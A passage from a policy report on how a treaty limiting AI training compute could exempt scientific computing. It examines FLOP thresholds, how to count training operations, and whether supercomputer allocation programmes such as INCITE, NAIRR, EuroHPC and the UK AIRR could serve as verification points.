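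A list of named sites would be easier to police than either threshold, since inspectors would know where to go. But it invites states to move restricted training to exempt sites, much as the Soviet Union tried to escape treaty limits on its army by moving divisions into its navy. It also makes the exemption depend on who owns the computer, even though scientists increasingly train models on commercial clouds.

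#### Type of model or data

The executive order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". This was a thousand times lower than the general threshold because officials worried about biological weapons. The genome model Evo 2, trained with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded this threshold, while the Swiss language model Apertus 70B, which took three times as much compute, would have been far below the general one.

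An agreement aimed at superintelligence would reverse that order, since a language model is much closer to a general-purpose system than a genome model is. A drafter worried about both dangers needs one rule that exempts genome models from the limits on general AI and another that requires a biosecurity review.

An exemption that uses the word "primarily" could exempt a model trained on a large amount of ordinary text. If a developer trained a model on 9 trillion tokens, as Evo 2's developers did, but made 40% of them ordinary text, it would still be primarily a DNA model. Yet it would have been trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text, about ten times as many as the language model BLOOM. "Only" is safer, with a small fixed allowance for labels and annotations, which many scientific datasets contain.

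#### Case-by-case approval

The MIRI draft's carve-out clause, the fourth paragraph of Article IV, lets the technical body authorise activities "such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and others that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow supervised runs above the Strict Threshold, and it can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Basic science is not among the examples, though it could qualify as another safe activity. Scientists have no right to a carve-out, because the clause provides only that the body "may" grant one. Either the United States or China can veto a carve-out.

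Without an exemption, a run above the Monitored Threshold needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present at the site. Either side can refuse, and Article IV sets no deadline. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, is less strict. Under that draft, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period repeatedly. Exemptions need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so no single country can block one. A university in Brazil or Switzerland would have good reason to prefer that version.

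### A ban with no compute limit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill before the US Congress, instead lists six "precursor" traits and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers.

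Neither trait describes a climate simulation or a genome model, so some science would need no exemption from that part of the bill. But a supercomputing centre could break the law without training anything, because the ban covers possession and internal use. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so a centre that stored such a model's weights for its users, or let staff use one to write code, might be in violation. Centres would also struggle to apply the rule to new training, because a model's traits can't be observed until it has been at least partly trained.

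Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill mentions no exemption for research. A summary can omit an exception, so a centre's lawyers would have to check the bill's definitions and prohibitions. They would have a strong incentive to be thorough, because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

### Four jobs under five rules

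Four jobs show where each type of exemption fails. The first is a climate simulation with no machine learning. The second is a genome model like Evo 2, at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The third is a coupled workflow like the Recycler, the plasma project on Frontier that trained a small network while its simulations ran. The fourth is a 70-billion-parameter language model like Apertus, trained by a university using more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the aim is to stop general-purpose AI above the Strict Threshold, only the first three should pass.

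| Exempt by | Climate simulation | Genome model | Coupled workflow | University language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of run | Passes | **Wrongly fails** | Passes if only training counts; **wrongly fails** if every chip-hour does | Fails |
| Stated purpose | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Wrongly passes** |
| Facility | Passes | Passes on a listed machine; **wrongly fails** on a commercial cloud | Passes | **Wrongly passes** |
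| Type of model or data | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Case-by-case approval | Passes without review | Depends on the reviewers | Passes, perhaps after a needless delay | Depends on the reviewers |

Raising or lowering the size limit would not fix the first row. ALIA-40B, the language model from Barcelona, took almost exactly as much compute as Evo 2, so any limit that allows one would also allow the other.

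Exempting computing by purpose or facility leads to the more dangerous mistake, because either rule would let a university train a language model of any size on its own supercomputer. A company with a university partner could do the same.

Exempting by type classifies all four jobs correctly, but only if the verifier knows what data the model was trained on. Genesis-Science-1, the language model that the US Department of Energy is developing for scientific work, would not qualify because it handles language and code. The United States would presumably insist on an exception, and other countries would then want one for their own models. Case-by-case approval is probably unavoidable for models of this kind, so the drafter should try to keep such cases few.

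### What to count

#### Which operations

A rule that counted only "operations that update weights" would be too narrow if taken literally, because nearly all the computation in training happens in the forward and backward passes that come before the update. The text should name the forward pass, the backward pass and the update.

Data generation is harder to handle because reinforcement learning can use more compute to generate attempts than to learn from them. If a developer generates ten attempts with a language model and trains it on only one, generation takes about 20 FLOP per weight for every 6 used in training. A rule that ignored generation would let the developer use more than four times the permitted compute. The EU AI Act's explanatory text avoids this by including synthetic data generation in a model's total. The MIRI definition covers reinforcement learning but leaves open how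 to count data that a separate model produced beforehand.

A workable rule would count data generation by trained networks but not ordinary simulations, such as the plasma project's. It would still count a simulation if the backward pass runs through it, as in Google's weather model NeuralGCM.

The MIRI draft's precision rule also needs attention because it relies on an undefined 16-bit equivalent. If this were calculated like the draft's measure of chip capacity, which multiplies operations by the number of bits, one FP64 operation would count as four 16-bit operations. A physics group that trained its network in FP64 would then reach the Monitored Threshold after only 2.5 × 10^21 actual operations, though the extra precision would not make the network more general.

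#### Which runs to add together

If each run is counted separately, a developer can split a large run into smaller ones that are permitted. Adding up all of a project's runs prevents this but also catches harmless work. A medical group that trained 10,000 small networks at 2 × 10^18 FLOP each would reach twice the Monitored Threshold, although each network used only one five-thousandth of it. Under the MIRI definition, which covers large hyperparameter searches, the group's runs would probably be added together.

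A better unit is the finished model. The total would include the compute from every run that contributed to the model's weights, including runs on other machines and separately trained copies that the developer later merged, but not discarded trials. However, developers learn from discarded trials, and a frontier laboratory can use a great deal of compute on them. The verifier could therefore still ask questions based on a project's overall total, but that total would not itself be a limit.

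#### Further training

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and many of those models' weights are public. If the compute from the original training counted towards the total, one hour of fine-tuning one of these models would break the ban. The MIRI draft therefore counts only the new training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. For a model with 70 billion weights, that allows about 240 billion tokens, far more than most scientific fine-tuning needs.

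Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A proportional rule like this would be bad for a ban, because it allows the most further training on the largest models. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, a third is about 30 times the Strict Threshold.

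The MIRI text has two flaws that a drafter should correct. First, its commentary says the lower limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement, but the definition of post-training also covers further training of models built afterwards. A group that built a weather network after the agreement came into force would face the lower limit whenever it updated the network with new observations. Second, the carve-out clause mentions runs above the Strict Threshold but not the post-training limit, so it is unclear whether the technical body may approve a scientific fine-tuning run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

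Any exemption by type must also take into account the weights from which training starts. A chemist might fine-tune a powerful language model only on molecular data. The data would qualify as scientific, but the resulting model could still write and program. The U.S. Department of Commerce addressed a similar problem by stating that a controlled model made abroad remained controlled after fine-tuning. An AI agreement could likewise treat any model derived from a general-purpose model as general-purpose.

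### How strict to be

The best argument for a strict rule is that wrongly allowing a dangerous general model can do much more harm than wrongly blocking a scientific one. Blocking a genome model would lose scientists time and some useful results, but someone can copy a dangerous model's weights in minutes, and no later inspection can undo that. Scher and colleagues add that once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use chips for inference as well as training, which would be much more intrusive.

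Exempt research could also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a group working under a science exemption made a comparable discovery, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could produce what previously took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

One argument for a light rule is that the strict one would catch a lot of ordinary work. A small university cluster can reach the Monitored Threshold in weeks, and its users would first have to disclose their code and data and get American and Chinese approval. The list of permitted techniques would also seriously constrain researchers whose job is to invent new ones. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a genome group that miscounted its FLOP could be accused of trying to build it.

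The number of runs could also overwhelm inspectors. If every hour on Jean Zay's H100 partition went to runs just above 10^22 FLOP, it would complete about 1,800 a year. The real number would be much lower, since many jobs are small or involve no training, but this is only one partition of one computer. Approving protein models would leave inspectors less time to look for hidden language models.

A rule that seems excessive may also fail to win support from people who share its aims. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause of several years may be necessary. Yet in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he argues that the bill "clearly goes too far".

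The strict argument is much stronger for general-purpose models than for narrow ones, and most of the scientific burden falls on narrow ones. That favours different rules for the two. A drafter could replace the single size exemption in Article IV with four clauses:

1. A program that does not change the weights of an AI model is not a training run.
2. Training needs no approval if the model's total, including every run that contributed to its weights, is below 10^22 FLOP.
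3. Above that, training on a declared machine is presumed approved up to 10^25 FLOP if the model, and any model it started from, learned only from measurements or simulations of nature. The verifier has 30 days to object.
4. All other training is subject to the ordinary limits, and the technical body must publish its reasons for any carve-out.

The climate simulation qualifies under the first clause, the coupled workflow under the second and the genome model under the third. The language model does not qualify unless its developers can justify a carve-out. A biosecurity rule would have to accompany these clauses, because the third would allow a genome model trained with more than four times as much compute as Evo 2.

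The third clause also gives developers the most reason to lie. A developer who disguised a language model as a scientific one could use ten times the compute that the Strict Threshold allows, and JUPITER could supply that much in about 12 days. The 30-day wait helps only if the verifier receives a specific description of the model and its data before the run begins, from someone who would face consequences if it were false.

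## Using peer-reviewed allocations as declarations

Scientists who want a lot of time on a public supercomputer already have to submit a written description of their project months before they start. A declaration to a verifier could build on this application. However, the application omits some of what a verifier needs, because its purpose is to help a centre choose the best science.

Three programmes allocate time on Frontier and Aurora. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) awards up to 60% of it. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) awards about 30%, for work that fits the Department of Energy's mission, and the directors of the two centres award the last 10% (INCITE, 2024). For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours (one node-hour is one node in use for one hour). It awarded time to 75 projects,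 according to OLCF (2026), the centre that runs Frontier.

### An INCITE application, step by step

INCITE's latest round, for work in 2027, opened in April 2026 and closed on 15 June. Its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* ask for a one-page summary and a narrative of up to 15 pages. The scientific case takes up about four pages of the narrative, and the objectives and milestones about six. The rest explains how the team will use the machine, including codes, software libraries and data storage.

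The team must also show that its code runs efficiently on many nodes, usually with timed tests. In one kind, the team runs the same problem on more and more nodes and shows how much faster it finishes. In the other, the team increases the problem size with the number of nodes, and the running time should stay roughly constant. AI applicants may submit other measurements, such as how busy the GPUs were or how much power they drew.

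A separate table lists the node-hours, software, tasks and dates for each milestone. In the slides for *INCITE Proposal Workshop*, Bykov (2025) also advises applicants to say how many large runs they plan and how many nodes and hours each will use. A verifier could use those figures to estimate the largest single training run that would fit within the plan.

Each proposal then goes to three main reviewers on a panel for its scientific field. Staff at both centres separately check whether the code is ready and the request reasonable. A committee of centre managers makes the final choice and may award less time than a team asked for. In the 2025 round the committee accepted 41% of new proposals, although 92% of all proposals were judged to deserve time.

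Successful teams start in January and report progress every quarter. According to ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*, Argonne stops a project's members from submitting jobs if a report is more than 30 days late, and disables their accounts after 90 days. Teams must also credit the centre in their publications, so outsiders can compare the results with the original plan.

This timetable would suit a verifier. More than six months pass between the June deadline and the first job, so a 30-day objection period, like the one in the exemption proposed above, need not delay any jobs.

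### Other programmes

Other large programmes award computing time based on written proposals. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) gives the terms of the latest ALCC call, and ALCF gives the number of awards in the previous round. ACCESS, which allocates time on American academic machines, sets different requirements for each size of project and explicitly welcomes machine learning in its policies.

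| Programme | Time it awards | Latest round | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora | 75 projects for 2026 | Leader, hours and abstract |
| ALCC | 10% to 30% of Frontier, Aurora, Polaris and NERSC's Perlmutter | 56 projects for 2025–26; new call in November 2025 | List of projects with summaries |
| NERSC's own programme | Most of Perlmutter | Yearly | List of projects |
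| ACCESS | Credits that users exchange for time on a particular machine | Most requests accepted all year | Searchable list of current projects |
| EuroHPC | The EU's share of the machines it helps to buy | Several deadlines a year | Titles and abstracts |

China's national supercomputing centres serve universities, government institutes and companies. An agreement would need the same information from them, however they award computing time, because otherwise the United States would declare far more than China.

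### Why hours are not enough

Every programme records how much time it awards, but the size of an award is weak evidence of what a project is doing. At 40% of 16-bit peak, a million node-hours on Frontier yields about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a run that reaches the Strict Threshold takes about 450,000 node-hours. The median INCITE award on Frontier in 2025 was 750,000 node-hours, according to Bykov. At least half of that year's 55 Frontier projects therefore had enough time for a banned run.

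Two of the 2026 awards listed by INCITE (2026) are the same size but fund different kinds of work. AuroraGPT, Argonne's language-model project, received 3 million node-hours on Aurora. It plans to train models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more weights on general text, computer code and scientific data. At the speed that the weather network AERIS sustained on Aurora, this award would yield about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Strict Threshold. A particle physics project led from Fermilab also received 3 million node-hours, 2 million on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier, to calculate the properties of particles made of quarks, and its abstract does not mention AI.

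A physics team would still find it hard to divert half its award to a language model. The centres' technical reviewers compare the hours requested with the measured speed of the code, so the team would have to falsify its tests or miss its milestones. Smaller diversions would be much easier. Reaching the Monitored Threshold takes only about 4,500 node-hours, less than 0.5% of a million-hour award. Reaching the draft's limit on further training of an existing model, 10^23 FLOP, takes about 45,000. A simulation campaign can easily use that many node-hours more or less than planned.

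A project can use more or less time than it was awarded. One that has used all its INCITE time can keep submitting jobs, which wait in the queue at lower priority. Centres also take back time from projects that are slow to use it. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, a project that has used less than 15% of its hours by 1 May can lose up to 15% of the unused balance. A verifier therefore needs to know the hours used as well as the hours awarded.

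### What the forms leave out

The full application contains much more than the public abstract, but INCITE releases none of it without the project leader's permission. An agreement would have to make disclosure to the verifier a condition of receiving computing time. Experts working outside the United States already read these applications and typically make up 10% to 15% of the reviewers, but they do so under confidentiality rules and not on behalf of their governments.

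Even the full application would leave some of a verifier's questions open.

| What a verifier needs | What an INCITE application contains |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Leader, team members, CVs and recent collaborators |
| Purpose | A detailed scientific case |
| Program | Codes, libraries and AI frameworks |
| Computing time | Node-hours for each milestone |
| Training data | A general description of what the project needs |
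| Model size | No specific question |
| Amount of training, in tokens or FLOP | No specific question |
| Model that training starts from | No specific question |
| What happens to the weights | Plans for storing and sharing data, but nothing specific to weights |

Whether a project is legal can depend on the missing numbers. One 2026 project will train a language model with 100 billion weights on the health records of American veterans, using 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora. The Frontier time alone could supply 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The abstract says that an average patient's history commonly exceeds 126,000 tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, one pass through a million such histories would take about 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, well above the Monitored Threshold. The run would reach the Strict Threshold at about 13 million histories, or fewer if the team repeated the data. The abstract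 gives the number of patients only as "millions of Veterans", so the run could be either allowed or banned.

Another project, at Oak Ridge, has 750,000 node-hours on Frontier to adapt Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion weights, to reason about genes and proteins. The award could supply about 16 times the draft's compute limit for further training. But Maverick uses only about 17 billion weights per token, so ordinary training on fewer than a trillion tokens would stay within the limit. The team also plans reinforcement learning, and any text the model generates for that should count towards the total.

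Five extra questions would fill most of the gap:

1. Will any job change the weights of an AI model? If not, skip the remaining questions.
2. For each model, how many weights will it have, how many will it use per token or example, and how many tokens or examples will it process, counting repeats? What is the total training FLOP, including work at other centres?
3. Which existing model, if any, will training start from?
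4. What will the training data contain, and will it include ordinary text, computer code or the output of another model?
5. Where will the team store the finished weights, and who will be able to use or download them?

The first four questions match the exemption clauses proposed earlier. The verifier uses the fifth to learn where a model will be after the project ends. Applicants should have to update their answers before starting any training the original answers did not cover.

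Many simulation groups would answer yes to the first question. For example, a Harvard project on batteries and catalysts will use accurate quantum calculations to produce training data for neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. These groups would need to give a few more numbers, but most of their networks would probably be far below the Monitored Threshold.

Asking these questions in the application, rather than on a separate form, means that the computing time a team requests has to be consistent with the training it declares. Otherwise, a team could exaggerate its project to get more time and understate its training to avoid scrutiny. Suppose a team requested 700,000 Frontier node-hours for training but declared only 10^23 FLOP. Its chips would be running at under 3% of peak, so a technical reviewer could ask what the other hours were for. The team might have an honest explanation,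 such as failed runs or tests, but it would have to give it. This check does not work if the team says it is running a simulation.

### Where the system is weakest

#### Time awarded by directors

Researchers can apply for the directors' 10% at any time, and centre managers judge the requests without the outside panels that INCITE uses. If INCITE's 38 million node-hours on Frontier in 2025 were 60% of the total, the directors' share was about 6.4 million, enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Individual awards run up to thousands of node-hours, according to Bykov, so a typical award could at most reach the Monitored Threshold. But the centres also use this time for their own strategic work, and a government that wanted to hide a training run would probably find it easier to use the directors' share than to go through peer review.

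Projects in this category also leave fewer records. According to an archived OLCF page from January 2021, *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, only the industrial ones had to file quarterly reports. The five questions should therefore apply to every project, whichever programme awards the time.

#### Projects that change course

A version of OLCF's computing policy archived in 2020 requires all users to stay within the scope of their approved project. INCITE also reviews multi-year projects annually and has refused to renew some whose scope had changed. But between these reviews, OLCF relies mainly on quarterly reports. About 210 Frontier nodes, or 2% of the machine, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three months, so a project could start and finish a banned run between two reports.

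Public documents can be unclear even about who is responsible for a project. OLCF names Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals as the recipient of 1.3 million Aurora node-hours for a drug-discovery project, while INCITE lists Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as the project's leader. INCITE lets projects change leaders, which may explain the difference. A verifier would need dated versions of each declaration to know who signed which version.

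#### Industrial users

Companies led 7.4% of INCITE's 2025 projects, and some of their awards are as large as any university's. For 2026, Type One Energy received 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier to simulate its planned fusion plant. Companies may keep their results secret if they pay the full cost of the computing, so a verifier might never see a publication to compare with the plan.

Secret projects still go through peer review and have to report on their progress. OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator’s Agreement* (2024) also requires the project leader to report any change of scope, so that the laboratory can reassess whether export controls apply. An AI agreement could include the same requirement and extend it to changes in planned training. The verifier would probably have to read the project details at the computing centre, under rules that protect trade secrets.

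#### Reviewers who look for good science

INCITE's reviewers ask whether a project is important, whether its methods are sound and whether the team can carry it out. A well-designed plan to train a very large language model could score highly on all three. The programme encourages AI proposals, and AuroraGPT's award shows that it will give a general language model a great deal of computing time.

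The scientific panels could still help with compliance, because their members would notice if a protein project had no use for the text it planned to train on. But they volunteer to compare research proposals, and a reviewer who admires a project has little reason to look for a treaty violation. The centre should give the five answers to separate staff, who would check the FLOP total and send any project above 10^22 to the verifier before the project receives its computing hours.

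## Who gets onto public AI computers, and how they are vetted

An INCITE project runs its first job more than six months after the application deadline. Governments have also set up programmes specifically for AI computing, which give access much faster. A small European company can get onto a supercomputer within two working days.

The main public AI computing programs are the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, the EuroHPC AI Factories and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR). Most of their tracks can supply enough computing for a run above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and the largest awards could pass the Strict Threshold of 10^24.

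### The US resource

NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a permanent operations centre for it, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. NAIRR matches applicants with computers that universities, federal agencies and companies provide. In January 2026 these included Vista in Texas, with 608 GH200s, and DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456 H100s (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*).

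Universities, nonprofits and public agencies may apply, and so may startups and small businesses with federal grants (ALCF's *NAIRR Program* gives the full list). Everyone on the project must work through an organisation physically in the United States, but only a few machines are restricted to US citizens. The proposal can be up to three pages long, and at least two reviewers read it. Applicants usually hear back by the end of the following month, though it can take three months. Review for a smaller start-up award takes up to two weeks.

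Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to list the models, software and datasets they need, explain how they will spread the work across processors, and show how they calculated their GPU-hours. Applicants must also name every team member, including students, and mention any export-controlled code. A reviewer could estimate the size of the largest training run from a careful answer, but the outline does not include the run's total FLOP. Results must be open, and NAIRR publishes each project leader's name.

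NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on a request, so the practical limit is the hardware. A team would need all of Vista for about seven weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 16 months, but an award lasts only 12.

One track offers much more computing power. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article from a company that helps people find grants, describes a partnership that gives selected teams access to "thousands of GB200 GPUs" at a new NSF facility in Texas. The facility's first supercomputer, Horizon, had 4,000 Blackwell GPUs running by July 2026, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). Together, those 4,000 GPUs could do 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^25 in about a month. The number of hours each team gets is not public.

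### The European AI Factories

An AI Factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer with support staff and services for AI users. Companies can apply for access through three tracks. For the smallest, Playground, EuroHPC checks only that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically suitable, and it can grant access in two working days (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). The middle track, Fast Lane, offers small companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval in four working days (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*).

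Larger requests go through a technical and peer review that takes ten working days. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the official call, lists a maximum of 4,644,864 GPU-hours per project on MareNostrum 5 in Spain. But the machine has a monthly cap of 339,000 GPU-hours, so a 12-month project could use only about 4.1 million. MareNostrum 5 and LUMI have stopped accepting new projects because of high demand.

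Researchers and public bodies use a separate track, which explicitly welcomes large language models. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) promises six months of access, starting within a month of each deadline. Slides from EuroHPC JU (2025) list allocations of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours. On nodes with four H100s, the largest allocation is 360,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what a company could use on MareNostrum 5.

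EuroHPC judges these scientific proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. None of these criteria requires a reviewer to work out a model's size or training time.

### The UK resource

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, runs three AIRR tracks. The Gateway track offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI in Bristol or Zenith in Cambridge. A staff member does a "light touch" review, and successful applicants get access in about a month, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A second track gives small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 hours for early work on AI products (UKRI, 2025).

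UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI in its largest track. The call closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start on 24 August. Applicants reviewed up to five of one another's proposals each, and UKRI planned to choose partly at random among those that scored well. Reviewers considered ethics and responsible research, but the published criteria did not mention model size.

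### What one award could train

The table assumes H100s or GH200s at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

| Track | Largest award | Time to a decision or access | FLOP | Highest limit passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | About a month | 1.4 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| UK small and medium organisations | 20,000 GPU-hours | Not stated | 2.8 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| UK open access | 1.4 million GPU-hours | Just over five weeks | 2 × 10^24 | Strict |
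| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days | 7 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| EuroHPC science | 90,000 node-hours | A month | 5 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 4.1 million GPU-hours in 12 months | 10 working days | 5.8 × 10^24 | Strict |
| NAIRR research | No stated maximum | One to three months | 7.6 × 10^24 with all of Vista for a year | Strict |

None of these awards reaches 10^25 at that rate, though the largest European one could if the team trained mostly in 8-bit numbers at high utilisation.

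Small awards can also add up. UKRI lets one researcher apply for any number of Gateway awards, provided each application stands alone. Eight awards would provide enough compute to exceed the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. Collecting them would be slow, though, because UKRI gives priority to newcomers.

### The planned gigafactories

EuroHPC's next machines will be much larger. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) seeks companies to build four medium and three large "gigafactories". Each medium site will start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s and later grow to at least 75,000. Each large site will start with at least 40,000 and grow to at least 100,000. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, with operations starting within 18 months.

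Most customers will be commercial, but governments will buy a guaranteed share of the computing time. If governments ask, the operator should try to provide "a single, undivided allocation" for very heavy work, such as training a large foundation model. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 12 days on 25,000 H100s, or three days on 100,000.

The tender has stricter rules on users than any other programme here. Operators must screen requests for access, and a public oversight body must approve any agreement with a non-EU customer that might raise security or strategic concerns. If a cloud company rents capacity and resells it, operators must also screen the final users.

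The tender also requires operators to keep all operational data, including telemetry, in the EU and to protect it from unauthorised access by other countries. This would create a problem for foreign verifiers such as the American and Chinese inspectors the MIRI draft relies on, who would want this data. Because the rule covers only unauthorised access, a treaty could permit theirs, but European governments would have to agree to it and change the operators' contracts.

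### Programmes built to say yes

All these programmes exist to expand AI research and development. The British government has promised to increase AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists "large-scale frontier AI training" among the services gigafactories will provide. Researchers at a 2024 NSF workshop named training large models as an immediate need and called national investment insufficient (Gil and Jha, *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, 2024).

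The scoring rules reflect this aim. UKRI's open access reviewers wanted evidence that a team's progress depended on getting more computing power. The same evidence would be a reason to look more closely at the application under an agreement that limits AI training. Staff who have promised a decision in four days would also find it hard to add a thirty-day treaty check.

There are still good reasons to use these programmes as gatekeepers. Before any training starts, they learn who the applicants are and what they plan to do, and they can refuse to release the computing hours. They also see more than a single centre does. NAIRR's matching committee includes every organisation that provides computing, and EuroHPC allocates time in several countries, so either could notice one team training a model on two machines.

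On the other hand, their reviewers have as little incentive as INCITE's to look for violations, and some applicants are barely reviewed. According to slides from EuroHPC JU (2025), winners of certain EU innovation awards pass "without further evaluation" and get priority. Strict vetting could also push people towards computers that a verifier sees less of. Gil and Jha found that many AI researchers already preferred their own clusters, which are always available when a conference deadline approaches. They also noted that exploratory AI research is hard to describe in advance, so an honest team's declaration might soon be out of date.

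As a compromise, the programmes could keep their fast decisions but release the hours in stages. Applicants would answer the five questions about model training proposed for INCITE and immediately get 2,500 H100-hours, about the least that a run of 10^22 FLOP needs. If they had declared a larger run, they would get the rest after the verifier's 30-day objection period. On an earlier AIRR track, UKRI similarly treated a newcomer's first month as a trial and held back the full award until the team had shown that its plan was feasible.

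The extra work looks manageable for the largest tracks. UKRI offered 8 million GPU-hours in its open access call, enough for at most 160 projects at the minimum size. The verifier would have much more to read if it also had to cover every small award across Europe.

### Checks on people

#### Stolen accounts

UKRI and NAIRR reject applications from personal email addresses. CINECA, which runs the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, requires a password and a second login step, and forbids users to share either (CINECA, 2024). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility requires every user to reapply each year and disables accounts that have been idle for a year.

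These measures make it harder for an outsider to get in. An outsider who does get in can use only the hours left in the victim's project, and the real team would probably notice if most of those hours disappeared. Smaller thefts are harder to spot. For example, a run of 10^22 FLOP would use only 0.5% of the largest UK award.

#### Front companies

A company can apply on behalf of someone who would not qualify. UKRI's financial rules make this harder, because a business has to list its project costs and pay for part of them. In industrial research, the computing award can make up at most 70% of a small company's eligible costs, so a shell company with no staff or other spending would struggle to qualify.

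EuroHPC requires applicants to be in an eligible country, and EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list more than 40 such countries. But a company's location does not show who will receive the finished model.

US export rules deal with this more directly. Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an American who helps train a model for a company headquartered in China may need a licence if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence, and a violation can bring criminal penalties. An AI agreement could also base its rules on whom a model is for, but it would need to drop the condition about military use, since a dangerous general model could begin as a commercial product.

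#### Sanctioned institutions and forbidden uses

Oak Ridge reviews each project for export controls. Its 2024 agreement for industrial projects bars applicants from countries on its restricted list (Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria). China is not on the list, so the project review matters more for Chinese applicants. In Europe, people and countries under an EU embargo are excluded from commercial access, according to slides from EuroHPC JU (2021). These lists stop a barred institute from applying under its own name, but not from working through a collaborator at an unlisted university.

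Bans on certain uses would not stop a large training run. The 2021 EuroHPC rules limit commercial work to civilian applications, and CINECA forbids any use that the EU AI Act prohibits. A company could train a general-purpose language model under both rules, because the model would be a civilian product and the Act does not ban large models.

The penalties are mostly loss of access. The *TGCC User Policy* (2025) allows CEA, the French atomic energy agency, to ban any user who breaks the rules of its computing centre. EuroHPC JU (2024) may reject future proposals from a whole research group if its leader fails to submit a final report. NAIRR leaves security arrangements to each provider, so the response to a breach would probably depend on the machine. Losing access would matter much less to a group that wanted one model and had already copied the weights elsewhere than to a university group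 that needs computing every year.

#### When the government is the user

All these checks depend on the computing centre wanting to keep the wrong people out. They would not stop a government that ordered its own centre to break the agreement. The government's project could have a respected leader, genuine accounts and no foreign members. The officials who decide which institutions to ban would work for the same government, and the project's reviewers might too.

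In Britain, UKRI and the science ministry can pause users' access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". The government could then use all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's GPUs to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in five to six days. The scientists whose jobs had stopped would not know what was running instead.

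## Numerical precision as a sign of what a job is

Applications and identity checks depend on what people say they will run, while measurements from the chips give a verifier some evidence of what they actually ran. Numerical precision is one of the simplest of these measurements. Simulation often needs FP64 and AI training does not, so a verifier might hope to tell them apart without seeing code or data.

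### Why simulation needs more digits

A computer rounds the result of almost every operation, and in a long simulation the rounding can matter. Suppose a cell of air in a climate model is at 300 kelvin and warms by 0.00001 kelvin at each step. Near 300, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so each new temperature is rounded back to 300. After a million steps the air should be at 310 kelvin, but the program still gives 300. In FP64 the gap between neighbouring numbers is about 0.00000000000006, so the total error after a million steps is less than a ten-millionth of a degree.

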